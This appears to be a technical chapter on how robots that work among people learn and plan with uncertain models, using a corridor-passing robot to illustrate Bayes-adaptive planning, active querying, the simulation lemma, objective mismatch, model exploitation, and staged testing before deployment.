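| Plan for three meetings | Total if p is 0.9 | Total if p is 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Always pass | 21 | −15 | 3 |
| Pass until someone refuses, then wait | 19.55 | −6.25 | 6.65 |
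| Know p in advance | 21 | 6 | 13.5 |

The plan is a gamble that does far better than waiting if p is 0.9 and far worse if p is 0.5. Whether the robot should take it also depends on the starting beliefs. If the engineers had given p = 0.9 a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.5, the plan would be worth 5.36 and the robot should wait. A Bayes-adaptive robot with an optimistic prior will therefore run experiments that lose more reward than they gain, and one with a pessimistic prior may never experiment.

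### When the robot has to learn about hidden states

The idea of planning over beliefs about a model is old. Ross, Pineau and colleagues (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach for Learning and Planning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, trace it to Bellman, who studied it in 1961 as "adaptive control". If the robot sees the whole state, it can use the transition counts from its Dirichlet or Beta distribution as part of the planning state. In the corridor, let y and n be the counts for yielding and refusing, including the starting counts, and let q = y/(y + n). With k meetings left, the value is the larger of

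2 + V_{k−1}(y, n), for waiting, and

q [10 + V_{k−1}(y + 1, n)] + (1 − q) [−20 + V_{k−1}(y, n + 1)], for passing.

With counts of 7 and 3, the average p is 0.7, the same as in the new building. But passing first is worth only about 5.1 over three meetings, compared with 6 for waiting. The robot is already fairly sure that p is near 0.7, so one more observation would change its belief less than in the new building.

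Counting is harder when part of the state is hidden, because the robot doesn't know which count to increase. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007), in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, solve this by making the counts part of the hidden state. As the survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out, each "hyper-state" contains a physical state s, a set of transition counts φ and a set of observation counts ψ. After action a, the probability of moving to s′ and observing o′ is

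[φ(s, a, s′) / Σₓ φ(s, a, x)] × [ψ(s′, a, o′) / Σₒ ψ(s′, a, o)]

and the model then adds one to each of the two counts it has just used. The robot keeps a probability distribution over hyper-states, so it can consider several explanations of the same events. Planning with this distribution balances three aims at once, which are to do the task, to find out the person's current state, and to improve the model.

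Exact planning soon becomes impossible. If the person has two possible hidden states, ten meetings allow 1,024 histories, and the counts can grow without limit. Ross and colleagues prove that a finite version of the problem can closely approximate the original's values. They tested approximate planners on three small problems, and both the model and the reward improved with experience. They left demanding real-world tests for later.

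*Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) introduces BA-POMCP, a planner that handles larger problems by sampling. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) explains that each simulation begins by drawing a state and a set of counts from the robot's current belief. The planner then tries a sequence of actions, favouring those that have produced high rewards or that it has rarely tried, and simulates what the robot would observe. It includes the total reward in the average for each action it used. After many simulations, the robot takes whichever first action has the highest average. The work per simulation doesn't depend on the number of states, although a harder problem may need more simulations for a good answer.

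This framework covers unknown transitions and observations, but it assumes the reward function is known. If the corridor robot is unsure about c, passing won't help it learn c, because observing a blockage doesn't show how much it bothered the person. Ross and colleagues note that when several models fit the data equally well, any of them will do for predicting future observations. This doesn't hold for choosing among reward functions, because those that predict the same behaviour can call for different plans in a new place.

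### Who bears the cost of an experiment

The calculation for three meetings adds up rewards as if they all went to the same person, but the first person faces a 30% chance of a blockage so that the robot can do better at later meetings. If people in this building yield only half the time, that chance is 50%. Most of the benefit goes to the robot's owner and to people who come later, and the first person hasn't agreed to take the risk.

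Designers could raise c to reflect this. Passing first has such a small advantage that c = 22 removes it, since the plan is then worth about 5.5. Designers could instead limit the risk to each person, for example by requiring the chance of a blockage to stay below 25%. The robot would then never make the first pass, and since it learns nothing about yielding while it waits, it would wait for as long as it worked there. A strict limit protects the first visitor, but it may make the robot slower than necessary for every later visitor.

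It is often better to make the experiment less risky. Engineers can run trials with staff who consent, although staff may yield more readily than visitors. Engineers can also reduce the harm from a refusal by padding the robot, slowing it down or giving it a way to back out. If c fell to 10 during a supervised trial, the first pass would be worth 4 and the robot would have no reason to wait.

### Asking for help

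A robot can also ask a question, which costs the person time but doesn't put them at risk. Doshi, Pineau and Roy (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning with Limited Reinforcement*, use a quantity called Bayes risk to guide active learning in POMDPs. The Bayes risk of an action is its expected loss compared with the best action for each possible model:

risk(a) = Σₘ b(m) [ maxₓ Q_m(x) − Q_m(a) ]

In the new building, passing has a risk of 0.5 × (2 + 5) = 3.5 and waiting has a risk of 2.5, so waiting is the safer guess. If someone who knows the building can tell the robot what to do, asking is worth 3.5 on average after subtracting 1 for the interruption, compared with 2 for waiting.

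Doshi and Roy's dialogue system for a robotic wheelchair asks its user for help when it is unsure which of its candidate POMDPs is right. In the corridor, if the robot asked "Should I go first here?" and a nurse said yes, it could rule out p = 0.5, assuming the nurse knows how people there behave and agrees with the robot about how bad a blockage is. An answer about the right action can therefore give the robot information about both transitions and rewards, though it may not show which was wrong.

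A robot that decides whether to ask by comparing the risk of its present decision with the penalty for asking can ask too rarely. Knowing p is worth 2.5 at one meeting but 6.85 over three, where it raises the best plan's average from 6.65 to 13.5. If the penalty is 5, the robot should ask when it expects three meetings, but under this rule it would guess. It can also ask too often if the designers set the penalty too low, and a wheelchair user can't easily get away from a chair that keeps asking questions.

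Li shows that a robot can learn more from each choice a person makes by measuring how long the person takes to decide. People tend to decide quickly between options they value very differently, so the response time indicates how strong a preference is. In simulations based on recorded human choices, adding response times to the choices reduced mistakes about which option a person liked best by up to 55%.

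### Probing another driver

Sometimes the robot can find out what it needs by making a small movement. Suppose the person in the corridor is equally likely to be attentive, and yield with probability 0.9, or distracted, and yield with probability 0.5. The robot can edge forward first, at a cost of 0.5. An attentive person reacts with probability 0.9 and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If the person reacts, the probability that they are attentive rises to 0.82 and passing is worth 4.8. If they don't, the robot waits. On average, this earns

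0.55 × 4.8 + 0.45 × 2 − 0.5 = 3.05

which is better than either waiting or passing straight away, and the robot can use the result in the same meeting.

Control theorists use the term "dual control", from Feldbaum's work in 1960, for actions that both control a system and reduce uncertainty about it. One way to get this behaviour is to add a bonus for information to the robot's reward, but the bonus applies whether or not the information is useful. If c were 200, the robot shouldn't pass even an attentive person. Edging forward would still reduce its uncertainty by about 0.4 bits, so with a bonus of 2 per bit, the robot would give up 0.5 in reward to learn something it couldn't use.

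Hu and Fisac (2022), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Human-Robot Interaction*, avoid the bonus. Their planner minimises expected cost over policies that depend on both the physical state x and the belief b:

V_k(x, b) = min over u of { cost(x, u) + E[ V_{k+1}(x′, b′) ] }

The next belief b′ depends on how the person responds to the robot's action u. Information is therefore valuable in planning only to the extent that it increases later reward.

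In their main example, a self-driving car wants to overtake a human driver. The driver may be more or less focused, and a focused driver makes room. The driver also prefers the left or the right lane. The car knows neither and plans in four steps:

1. It uses the Boltzmann choice model to predict each kind of driver, and approximates the prediction with a Gaussian so that it can update its belief quickly.
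2. It builds a tree of possible futures. At each of the first few time steps, the tree branches into several samples of the driver's type and response, and the car updates its belief on every branch.
3. After that, it extends each branch without further branching or learning from observations, to keep the tree small.
4. It finds the controls with the lowest average cost over the whole tree, carries out the first one and plans again.

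Hu and Fisac compared this method with four other planners in simulation. All five updated their beliefs about the driver in the same way while driving. One of the alternatives used an information bonus, and the other three didn't take future learning into account. Hu and Fisac ran 100 trials for each setting of each planner.

The new method gave the best trade-off between cost and collisions. The planner with the information bonus also had few collisions, but its costs were consistently higher. In one trial, the car using the new method approached along the middle of the road, which helped reveal the driver's preferred lane. When the driver's preference changed after six seconds, the car turned sharply and avoided a crash, while the cars using the three planners that ignored future learning all crashed. In another trial, the car using the new method overtook safely within six seconds. A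 car using one of the other planners stayed behind the driver for the full ten seconds because the planner never learned that the driver would make room.

The results come only from simulated people, and in the overtaking task Hu and Fisac generated their behaviour with the same game-theoretic method that the car used to predict it. The car therefore had the right kind of model and only needed to find its parameters. A real driver might respond to probing in a way that isn't in the model, such as braking hard or speeding up in anger, and the car could draw the wrong conclusion from it.

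The planner was also slow. Each decision took 0.48 seconds with one person and 4 seconds with three, although the simulation moved in steps of 0.2 seconds. The planner without future learning took 0.18 seconds with one person. Hu and Fisac suggested pruning the tree or dividing the computation but had not yet shown that this would be fast enough in traffic.

Their planner penalized collisions heavily but did not forbid them, and at its boldest settings the collision rate reached almost 15%. A designer can add a limit on the probability of a collision, or a separate safety filter that overrides the plan before a crash becomes unavoidable. *SHARP* uses such a filter, which doesn't rely on predictions of the person's likely actions. With a filter, the robot can probe only where it could still avoid a crash if the person responded badly. This reduces what the robot can learn, but it makes the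 other driver's safety depend less on whether the robot's model is right.

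## Finding and repairing model errors that spoil the plan

A safety filter can prevent a crash, but the robot will keep planning badly if its model is wrong. Engineers need to find and repair the errors that make its plans worse, and it helps to know first how much reward the robot could lose from an error of a given size.

### The simulation lemma

In 2002, Kearns and Singh proved the simulation lemma, which limits how far a policy's value in the learned model can be from its value in reality.

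Suppose every reward lies between 0 and R_max, and the learned reward is wrong by at most ε_R. Let ε_P be the largest total error in any state's transition probabilities, where the total is the sum of the absolute errors over all next states. If the corridor robot's estimate of p is 0.01 too high, its estimate of the chance of a refusal is 0.01 too low, so ε_P is 0.02.

For a fixed policy, let V be the real value and V̂ the value in the learned model. Each satisfies Bellman's equation without the maximum. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

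V(s) − V̂(s) = [r(s) − r̂(s)]

 + γ Σₛ′ [T(s′ | s) − T̂(s′ | s)] V(s′)

 + γ Σₛ′ T̂(s′ | s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

where r and T are averages over the policy's actions. Let Δ be the largest difference between V and V̂ in any state. The top line is at most ε_R and the bottom line is at most γΔ.

For the middle line, note that V always lies between 0 and R_max/(1 − γ). The probability errors add up to zero, so we can subtract the midpoint of that range from every V(s′) without changing the sum. What is left of each V(s′) is no larger than R_max/(2(1 − γ)), so the middle line is at most γ ε_P R_max/(2(1 − γ)). Therefore

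Δ ≤ ε_R + γ ε_P R_max/(2(1 − γ)) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives the lemma:

Δ ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γ ε_P R_max/(2(1 − γ)²)

With γ = 0.95, ε_P = 0.02, ε_R = 0 and rewards from 0 to 1, the bound is 3.8, while policy values can range from 0 to 20. The loss from planning in the model can be twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the best policy by 3.8 and overvalue another by 3.8. The planner could then choose a policy that is 7.6 worse than the best one.

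This is a lot for an error of one percentage point, and the real loss is often much smaller. One reason is that the lemma counts the same error repeatedly. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that it assumes the model can misplace another ε_P of probability at every step, even after it has misplaced all there is. With ε_P = 0.12, the bound is 22.8, although no policy can be worth more than 20. By tracking how far the real and predicted distributions still overlap, they replace it, for rewards from 0 to 1, with

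1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_P/2))

The bound is 3.2 in the first example and 10.7 when ε_P is 0.12. They also prove that no smaller bound holds in general. In their worst case, a state gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, but the learned model predicts a small chance at each step of falling into a trap that gives no reward.

Most errors are less harmful than an imaginary trap. If the real values of all states differ by at most 1 instead of 20, the derivation above gives 0.19 instead of 3.8. The lemma also uses the largest error in any state, even one the robot never enters. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version that averages the error over the states the policy visits in the learned model. Its constant is twice as large, but if the error of 0.02 affects only one step in fifty, the bound falls from 3.8 to 0.15.

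*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concludes from the lemma that reward errors are less serious than transition errors, because they are divided by 1 − γ only once. In the example, a reward error of 0.02 could change the value by at most 0.4. This comparison is fair for errors of equal size, but robots around people may have much larger errors in the reward. The corridor robot's demonstrations, for example, were consistent with any c between 11 and 40.

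### Accurate models that plan badly

Engineers usually train a transition model to give recorded transitions a high probability. The usual justification is the simulation lemma, which implies that a model with no errors would produce the right plan. But limited data and model capacity make some errors unavoidable, and the training doesn't account for which ones affect the plan. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) traces the term "objective mismatch" to a 2020 study by Lambert and colleagues, which found that greater model accuracy often did not lead to more reward.

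Suppose people in a hospital corridor yield 90% of the time, or 10% of the time if they are pushing a bed, as they are in 2% of meetings. One model leaves out beds and predicts a 0.884 probability of yielding for everyone, which is the correct average. A second model includes beds and predicts 0.1 for people pushing them, but 0.8 for everyone else. The first model has the slightly better average log loss, 0.359 against 0.361. With c = 20, however, it makes the robot pass in front of beds, at an expected loss of 19 each time. The second model leads to the right plan at every meeting.

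*Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) measured this effect in a small grid world where an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six of the twelve state variables matter for the task, and the other six are distractions such as a blinking light. Adding noise to one group or the other produced two models whose total errors differed by 1%. The planner succeeded 37% of the time when the noise was mainly on the variables that mattered, and 97% of the time when it was only on the distractions.

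Across 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total error and −0.84 with error in the relevant variables alone. However, the researchers had added noise to most of those models. Among the seven learned from data, neither measure reliably predicted success.

Which errors matter also depends on the task. When Wang and colleagues changed the rules so that a coloured light showed which of two goals was safe, the success rate with a model that predicted the light badly fell from 97% to 82%. A corridor robot could have the same problem if its engineers switched it from deliveries to guiding visitors.

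Models of people have this mismatch too. Jiang and colleagues studied simulated drivers and handover partners, and scored realism partly by the Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of generated and recorded movements. In the handover task, they tried 14 ways of representing the movements, and in all of them the partner with the best Fréchet score produced the worst robot policy.

### Training the model for the decision

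If accuracy is the wrong target, engineers can train the model for its effect on the plan. Wei, Lambert and colleagues sort the 46 papers they reviewed into four approaches:

- Distribution correction reweights the data to allow for differences between the recorded situations and those the current policy meets.
- Control as inference treats learning the model and choosing actions as one problem of probability, and derives both training objectives from it.
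- Value equivalence looks for a model that predicts the right values, whether or not it predicts the right states.
- Differentiable planning makes the planner part of the program being trained, so that training can adjust the model directly to improve the plan.

Value equivalence is the most common. A value-aware loss penalises the middle line of the simulation lemma's derivation:

[ Σₛ′ (T(s′ | s, a) − T̂(s′ | s, a)) V(s′) ]²

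In the hospital, yielding is worth 10 and refusing is worth −20, so the loss multiplies an error in p by 30. The average loss is about 11.3 for the model that ignores beds and 8.8 for the one that recognises them. Training with this loss would therefore favour the model that plans better. *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning* (2026) describes related methods that give more weight to situations where a small change in the policy would change the reward most.

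These methods make the most sense when the model is too small to predict everything and the task will stay the same. If c later rises from 20 to 50, the values change, and a model trained for the old values may be inaccurate where accuracy now matters. The robot also has to estimate V while it is still learning, so early mistakes in V can distort the model.

Randomness causes a further problem. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) shows that value-aware losses, as normally used, do not always recover the correct model and value function. These include the loss used by MuZero, a game-playing program. An earlier paper, *λ-models* (2023), proves that MuZero's joint learning of the model and values is biased in random environments, even if the correct model is among those it could learn.

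The corridor example shows how this kind of bias can arise. Suppose training draws an outcome from the model and penalises the squared difference between its value and that of the actual outcome. If p is 0.8, the average penalty is 288 for a model that also predicts 0.8, but 180 for one that predicts 1. Training would therefore push the estimate to 1, and the robot would act as if everyone yields. Voelcker and colleagues propose corrections, and find that models that represent chance properly still have an advantage.

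A model can predict the value of every action correctly and still miss a danger. Suppose half of people yield and half refuse and block the robot, so that passing is worth −5 on average. A model could give the same value by predicting that everyone hesitates, for a reward of −5, and that nobody blocks the robot. A limit on the chance of a blockage would have no effect with that model, because it predicts that blockages never happen.

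Simpler remedies can also make planning worse. When Wang and colleagues gave relevant variables more weight in training, success fell from 75% to 35%. When they dropped the irrelevant variables, it fell to 4%, because the model's predictions drifted away from its training data. Giving more weight to decisive events, such as picking up a key, raised success to 79%, but that gain is within the margin of error. For robots that work around people, it is probably sensible to keep training for accuracy, collect extra examples of decisive events, such as those involving beds or refusals, and choose between the resulting models by how well the robot plans with them.

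### Model exploitation

A planner that searches for high predicted rewards favours manoeuvres whose rewards its model overestimates, a problem called model exploitation. Suppose 100 manoeuvres are all really worth 2, and the model's error for each is random with a standard deviation of 1. The highest prediction will be about 4.5. With 10,000 manoeuvres, it will be about 5.9. A more thorough search therefore finds larger errors, and the robot's actual reward falls further short of the prediction.

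*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a learned model exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the real transitions rank them the other way round. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the robot can choose from a large enough set of policies, unless the model ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. The definition counts a reversal even if the two policies differ by a tiny amount of reward, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The paper also proposes a relaxed definition that tolerates small losses, and derives a planning horizon within which the robot can avoid exploitation under that definition.

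Pessimistic planning limits the damage but leaves the errors in the model. Engineers can correct them by recording more transitions, though this may be dangerous or expensive.

### Repairing transitions from judgements of realism

Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people to compare predictions instead. Few people could program a robot's physics, but nearly everyone can see that a robot should not go through a wall. A person looks at two short predicted clips and says which is more realistic. The method uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but replaces a clip's total reward with the logarithm of its probability under the model:

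ℓ(clip) = Σₜ log T̂(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t)

If the model assigns a probability of 0.3 to the robot passing straight through a person and 0.1 to the person blocking it, the formula gives a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 0.25, that the judge will call the blockage more realistic. When the judge does, training raises the probability of the blockage relative to that of the impossible pass.

The question has to be about which clip is more realistic. If people are asked which clip shows the robot doing better, they might choose the one in which it takes a short cut through the wall, and that answer would reinforce the error.

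RENEW starts with an ensemble of models and chooses situations where they disagree. It generates possible transitions in those situations, collects comparisons, retrains the models and measures the disagreement again. Choosing the situations this way matters because each comparison provides little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained models from scratch without this selection, they needed about a million comparisons to match a model trained on 1,000 observed transitions.

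Repairing an existing model took far fewer comparisons. On 10×10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the program chose situations at random. On 20×20 mazes, the advantage over random choice was smaller (94.9% compared with 93.2%). In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, RENEW improved the original model, while comparisons from randomly chosen situations made it worse.

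The labels came from a program instead of people. The program knew the true next state and picked the prediction closer to it, and each clip lasted a single step. The maze results measure the model's accuracy, so they don't show how much reward a planner would gain.

The method seems better suited to physics than to human behaviour. People can tell that a pedestrian shouldn't vanish, but they may not know whether 70% or 80% of visitors yield. If they always judge yielding more realistic because it is more common, the formula will push p towards 1. The robot would then plan as if everyone yields, so engineers should still estimate such frequencies from recordings.

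### Feedback for models that predict video

*Learning Robotic World Models with Semantic and Visual Feedback* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses an AI model to judge predicted video for robots that plan from camera images. The system, RoboImagine, first learns to predict video from recordings of robots. It then generates four possible futures from the same images, actions and written instruction. The judge compares every pair in both orders and picks the one that shows more progress on the task. A second score measures how closely each future matches the recorded one, both pixel by pixel and in general appearance. Training combines the two scores, weighting task progress at 0.25 and visual match at 0.75, and makes the higher-scoring futures more likely.

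On RT-1, a collection of real robot recordings, this improved a standard measure of pixel accuracy by 1.26 decibels, or roughly a quarter less squared error, compared with continuing ordinary training for the same number of updates. A measure of perceptual difference fell by 11.93%. The extra training also took more computation. Visual feedback alone gave the sharpest predictions, but the combination scored higher with a separate AI evaluator.

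The judge is given neither the robot's numerical actions nor what really happened next, so it could prefer a video in which the robot succeeds even though the actions should have made it fail. Video models already tend to predict success too often, and the visual score is the main protection against making this worse. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that relying on image quality scores repeats the objective mismatch, and Wu and colleagues' headline results are image quality scores. Better images may well help a planner, but that needs a separate test.

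### Losing confidence at run time

Some errors will appear only when the robot is already working among people. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, let the robot respond to them within seconds. Their robot predicts people with a Boltzmann choice model and treats β as a measure of how well the model fits this person at this moment. After each action a, it updates its belief about β:

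b′(β) ∝ P(a | s, β) b(β)

If the person acts as the model predicts, high values of β become more likely. If not, the belief shifts to low values, and the predictions spread over more of the places the person could go.

Suppose moving aside is worth 1 more to the person in the corridor than walking straight on. The robot assigns probability 0.9 to β = 2 and 0.1 to β = 0, at which the model has no predictive value. It therefore predicts that the person will move aside at the next step with probability 0.84. If the person walks straight on, the probability of β = 2 drops to 0.68 and the prediction to 0.76. After a second step straight on, they drop to 0.34 and 0.63. With this prediction as p and c = 20, the robot would pass before the first step or after it, but waits after the second.

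Fisac and colleagues combine these predictions with a worst-case limit on how far the robot can stray from its planned path to bound the probability of a collision. In *Bridging Safety and Learning in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bajcsy (2022) reports tests with a small drone and real pedestrians. The drone relied on a wrong prediction and collided when β was fixed at a high value, but when β was inferred, it avoided a pedestrian who turned unexpectedly. In a simulated room where someone walked around a spill missing from the robot's model, a robot with a fixed low β made large detours, one with a fixed high β came dangerously close, and one that inferred β made a small detour.

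Bajcsy applies the same idea to cars merging at a roundabout. The robot car plans more boldly while the other driver reacts as its model predicts, and returns to guarding against any possible manoeuvre when the driver departs from those predictions. In simulation, a version that could not detect this mismatch crashed.

Bajcsy calculated that, in a map of a bookstore, the robot would need at least 0.9 to 2.7 seconds to detect that a person was doing something outside its model, depending on where the person started. Someone walking at 1.3 metres a second would cover 1.2 to 3.5 metres in that time, so the robot also needs room to stop. The monitor also can't find errors about actions the robot hasn't tried. If the robot has never approached anyone at double speed, β may be high until the first fast approach.

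Engineers can't tell from a drop in β what went wrong, and the robot will make the same mistake with the next person unless someone corrects the model. They can log each drop in β and look for places or groups of people where drops are frequent. In the hospital, they would probably find frequent drops near the beds.

### Testing before and during use

The cheapest tests should come first, and each should use the version of the model that the robot will run.

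1. Test one-step predictions on recordings the model has not seen. Hold back whole people and buildings, because moments from the same encounter are too alike for a fair test. Score refusals, beds and other decisive events separately. The model fails if it is much worse on these events than on average, if people yield 60% of the time when it predicts 80%, or if it does no better than assuming a constant speed.

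2. Let the model predict from its own predictions for as many steps as the planner looks ahead, and compare the result with what happened. A model can pass the first test and fail here because its errors compound. Signs of failure include predicted people who freeze or walk through walls, and 95% ranges that contain the real position much less than 95% of the time.

3. Run the planner with the model in a separate simulator, and compare the reward it expected with the reward it got. A large shortfall suggests model exploitation. So does a model that keeps getting more accurate while the plans get worse, which *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports for a simulated lunar lander. Engineers should also try the plans that the model rejected. In *D-JEPA* (2026), each model preferred a failing plan from eight of 96 starting points, although a successful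 plan was available.

4. Change the simulated people. Jiang and colleagues tested each driving policy against eight driver models, all fitted to recordings that the training drivers had not used. The corridor robot should meet people who yield less often, react late or head for a goal it doesn't know about. It fails if its reward collapses with one kind of partner, or if its confidence stays high while its predictions are wrong. The most realistic partners may not be the best ones to train with, as the reckless simulated drivers showed, so a policy's score with its own training partner says little.

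5. Hold supervised trials with people who have agreed to take part. Start with a slow, padded robot and someone ready to stop it, and record the robot's forecast before each meeting. Failure includes near misses, frequent interventions by the supervisor, and people yielding less than the robot predicted. It also includes people stopping or taking long detours to avoid the robot, even if the robot's own reward looks good. A short trial can't establish that serious events are rare. After 300 passes without a collision, the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

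When a trial fails, engineers should add the case to the earliest test that could have caught it. If they retrain the model, they should start again from the first test, since a repair in one place can cause errors in another, as the Sokoban result showed.
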